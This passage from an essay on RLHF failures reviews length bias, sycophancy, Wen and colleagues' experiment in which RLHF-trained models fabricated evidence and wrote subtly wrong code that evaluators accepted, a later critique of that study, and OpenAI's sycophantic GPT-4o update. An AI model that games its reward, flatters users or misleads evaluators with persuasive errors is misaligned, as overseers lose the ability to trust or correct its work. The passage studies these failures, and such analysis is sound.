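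The length findings neither support nor weaken the argument's last premise, that more capable models make errors people are less likely to notice. Anyone can see that an answer is long, and none of the 2023 studies tested the premise.

### What length added to the evidence from sycophancy

Researchers could follow length bias through the whole process because they could count tokens in the same way at every stage, whether the answers were chosen by raters, scored by reward models, written by policies or evaluated by judges. Sycophancy is harder to measure because it depends on what the user believes.

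By studying length, Singhal and colleagues could also estimate how much of the reward gain came from longer answers. Sharma's group gave no comparable estimate for agreement.

Most importantly, the length findings showed that a reward based only on token count could match a learned reward model on the usual win rate. A developer therefore could not have told from the win rate whether the reward model had learned anything about quality. The learned reward model may still have been useful, since the two policies may have improved in different ways. Singhal and colleagues concluded that even when answers are judged to have improved, a technique as complex as RLHF may not be working as expected.

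According to Singhal and colleagues, earlier researchers had noticed that answers were getting longer but largely dismissed this as an artefact of PPO. The growth was visible for about three years before anyone measured how much of the apparent progress depended on it.

### How researchers read the findings at the time

Researchers mostly treated the result as an engineering problem. In *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* (Interconnects, 2023), Nathan Lambert said the study measured something his team at Hugging Face, an AI company, had constantly run into. He attributed the longer answers to how developers collect preference data and to the lack of a penalty for length. He also placed the study in a group of empirical papers he thought were probably the year's most important.

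Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling*, first posted in 2023 and later revised, lists verbosity as a sign of over-optimization in ChatGPT, along with self-doubt, refusals, repeated phrases and hedging. It cites a 2023 talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, for this list. Lambert and Calandra argue that the reward model gives too much credit to phrases that don't help the user, and that reinforcement learning exploits this. They blame a common assumption that a model is improving as long as its reward is rising.

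Shen and colleagues similarly called length a shortcut that reward models use, and in early 2024 Park and colleagues called verbosity a case of reward exploitation. These writers were discussing a faulty training signal and did not present length as evidence that more capable models would learn to mislead people.

### The case for treating length as a minor fault

There is a good case that the length findings add little to the worry that models learn to please raters. A developer can see padding by reading the answers, without a special test, and OpenAI acknowledged ChatGPT's verbosity on the day it launched.

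A model can also pad its answers without any intent or any understanding of the rater, whereas the sycophants Cotra describes want approval and work out how to get it. Policies rewarded by a formula that counted tokens wrote longer answers with no rater involved, so longer answers are no evidence that a model has learned what people like or wants to please them.

The history of length bias can be read as a success. OpenAI's researchers measured it in 2020, others traced it to reward models in 2023, AlpacaEval's developers corrected their benchmark in 2024, and several newer reward models penalize verbose answers. If other biases are like this one, developers can deal with them as they arise, and the argument's alarming conclusion doesn't follow.

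Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, classified the length result similarly. They distinguished between exploiting a reward model and exploiting the people it stands in for. They argued that exploiting the reward model is less harmful, because people who recognize a bad answer can reject it, and easier, because the policy receives the reward model's scores during training but never sees the human evaluators' ratings. They listed the length result as unintended but not misleading, and said that developers can usually catch such failures by reading a few examples.

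They were not quite accurate when they wrote that a model trained on Stack Exchange votes had produced lengthy answers of reduced quality. In the Llama-7B study, the AI judges preferred the Stack policy's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time, and length explained less of the reward gain on the Stack data than on the other datasets. A developer who read a few of those answers would have noticed that they were long, but would have found it much harder to tell how much of the improvement was real.

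### Whether length was fixable because it was countable

A natural reply is that developers could correct length bias only because they could measure length. On this view, the biases to worry about are the ones nobody knows how to measure, and correcting length bias doesn't show that developers can correct those.

Length kept causing trouble well after 2020, even though developers could measure it. Answers kept growing under DPO in 2024 and under rubric-based rewards in 2026. Some corrections overshot, and one length penalty was followed by lower accuracy and more confident wording. Developers could easily count tokens, but they needed to measure padding, which depends on what the reader already knows and wants.

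A better training signal can also reduce biases that no one has first measured or specifically targeted. Adding random pairs to the WebGPT data roughly halved the correlation between length and score, although Singhal and colleagues had not designed the method to reduce length bias. Sharma's group made a preference model select less sycophantic answers by having the user ask for truthful ones.

So the reply is too strong as a claim about what developers can fix, but it identifies a selection effect. Singhal and colleagues focused on length because it was the most prevalent of the simple features. Finding it doesn't show whether there are subtler biases, or how many of them they would have missed. To find out, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer and evaluators can easily get it wrong.

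### Wrong answers that convinced people

Wen and colleagues built such a test. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote code to solve an algorithmic problem. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct.

They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model for each task and then trained it with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

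The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering and 10 students experienced in Python. They judged answers from before and after RLHF to 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgments.

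RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved of their answers more often. The table's last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward trained on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
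| Reading, reward trained on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the first reward, the evaluators were less accurate than random guessing. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before RLHF).

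The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's, but the evaluator caught only the earlier model's mistake.

This experiment measured the effect on people, not on a reward model or an AI judge as the length studies did. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards had caused the effect.

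Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later gave a different explanation of the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o classified about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two choices and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage.

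Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both the policy and the reward model the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they kept the other changes but again provided only part of the passage, accuracy stayed close to that level.

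They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. But in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result. The original researchers replied there that cutting text is common in RLHF software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated real raters, who don't have time to check long documents.

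The reading model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and its reward model couldn't recognize one, so correctness had almost no effect on the score, but a more persuasive argument could still raise it. People then accepted more wrong answers even though they had the passage. Given the critique, the experiment is good evidence that RLHF can make errors harder to spot when being right isn't rewarded, but weak evidence that it does so in ordinary training, where a model can often score well by being right.

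Such conditions would be a mistake in a reading exercise, but they may be unavoidable on tasks that raters can't judge. Casper and colleagues cited a study in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the problem grows with capability, because it used only one model for each task. Shapira and colleagues give a reason why it might not. If a starting model assigns such high probability to the correct facts that it almost never endorses a user's false belief, training has very little sycophancy to amplify. But a more capable model might also produce persuasive errors that a weaker one never would, and a large reward can make a rare behaviour common. For example, if one in 100 of the starting model's answers contains a convincing fabrication that scores three points more than the alternatives,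 the ideal policy under a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ fabricates in about 80% of its answers.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew in April 2025, is a clearer case of evaluators sharing a bias with the training signal. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward, and the measures it used to test the update on a small group of users before launch included the same kind of clicks. Those users seemed to like the new model. Its other behaviour tests generally looked good too, but none of its required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

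Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data as a reward at all was risky, because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

This fits Casper and colleagues' warning that training and evaluation tend to fail together when both rely on approval. It is less useful as evidence about hired raters, since the new reward came from users reacting to answers in their own conversations. OpenAI's explanation was also tentative. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and it published no figures on how much users' reactions had contributed.

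The fault also wasn't hard to see once the model was in wide use. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's instructions two days after completing the release. Researchers had been measuring sycophancy since 2022, so OpenAI could have tested for it before launch.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block releases over behaviour problems even when the numbers looked good. Relying more on testers should help with faults they can sense, as some did with GPT-4o, but less with errors like those in the reading experiment, where RLHF made people more likely to accept a wrong answer with complete confidence.
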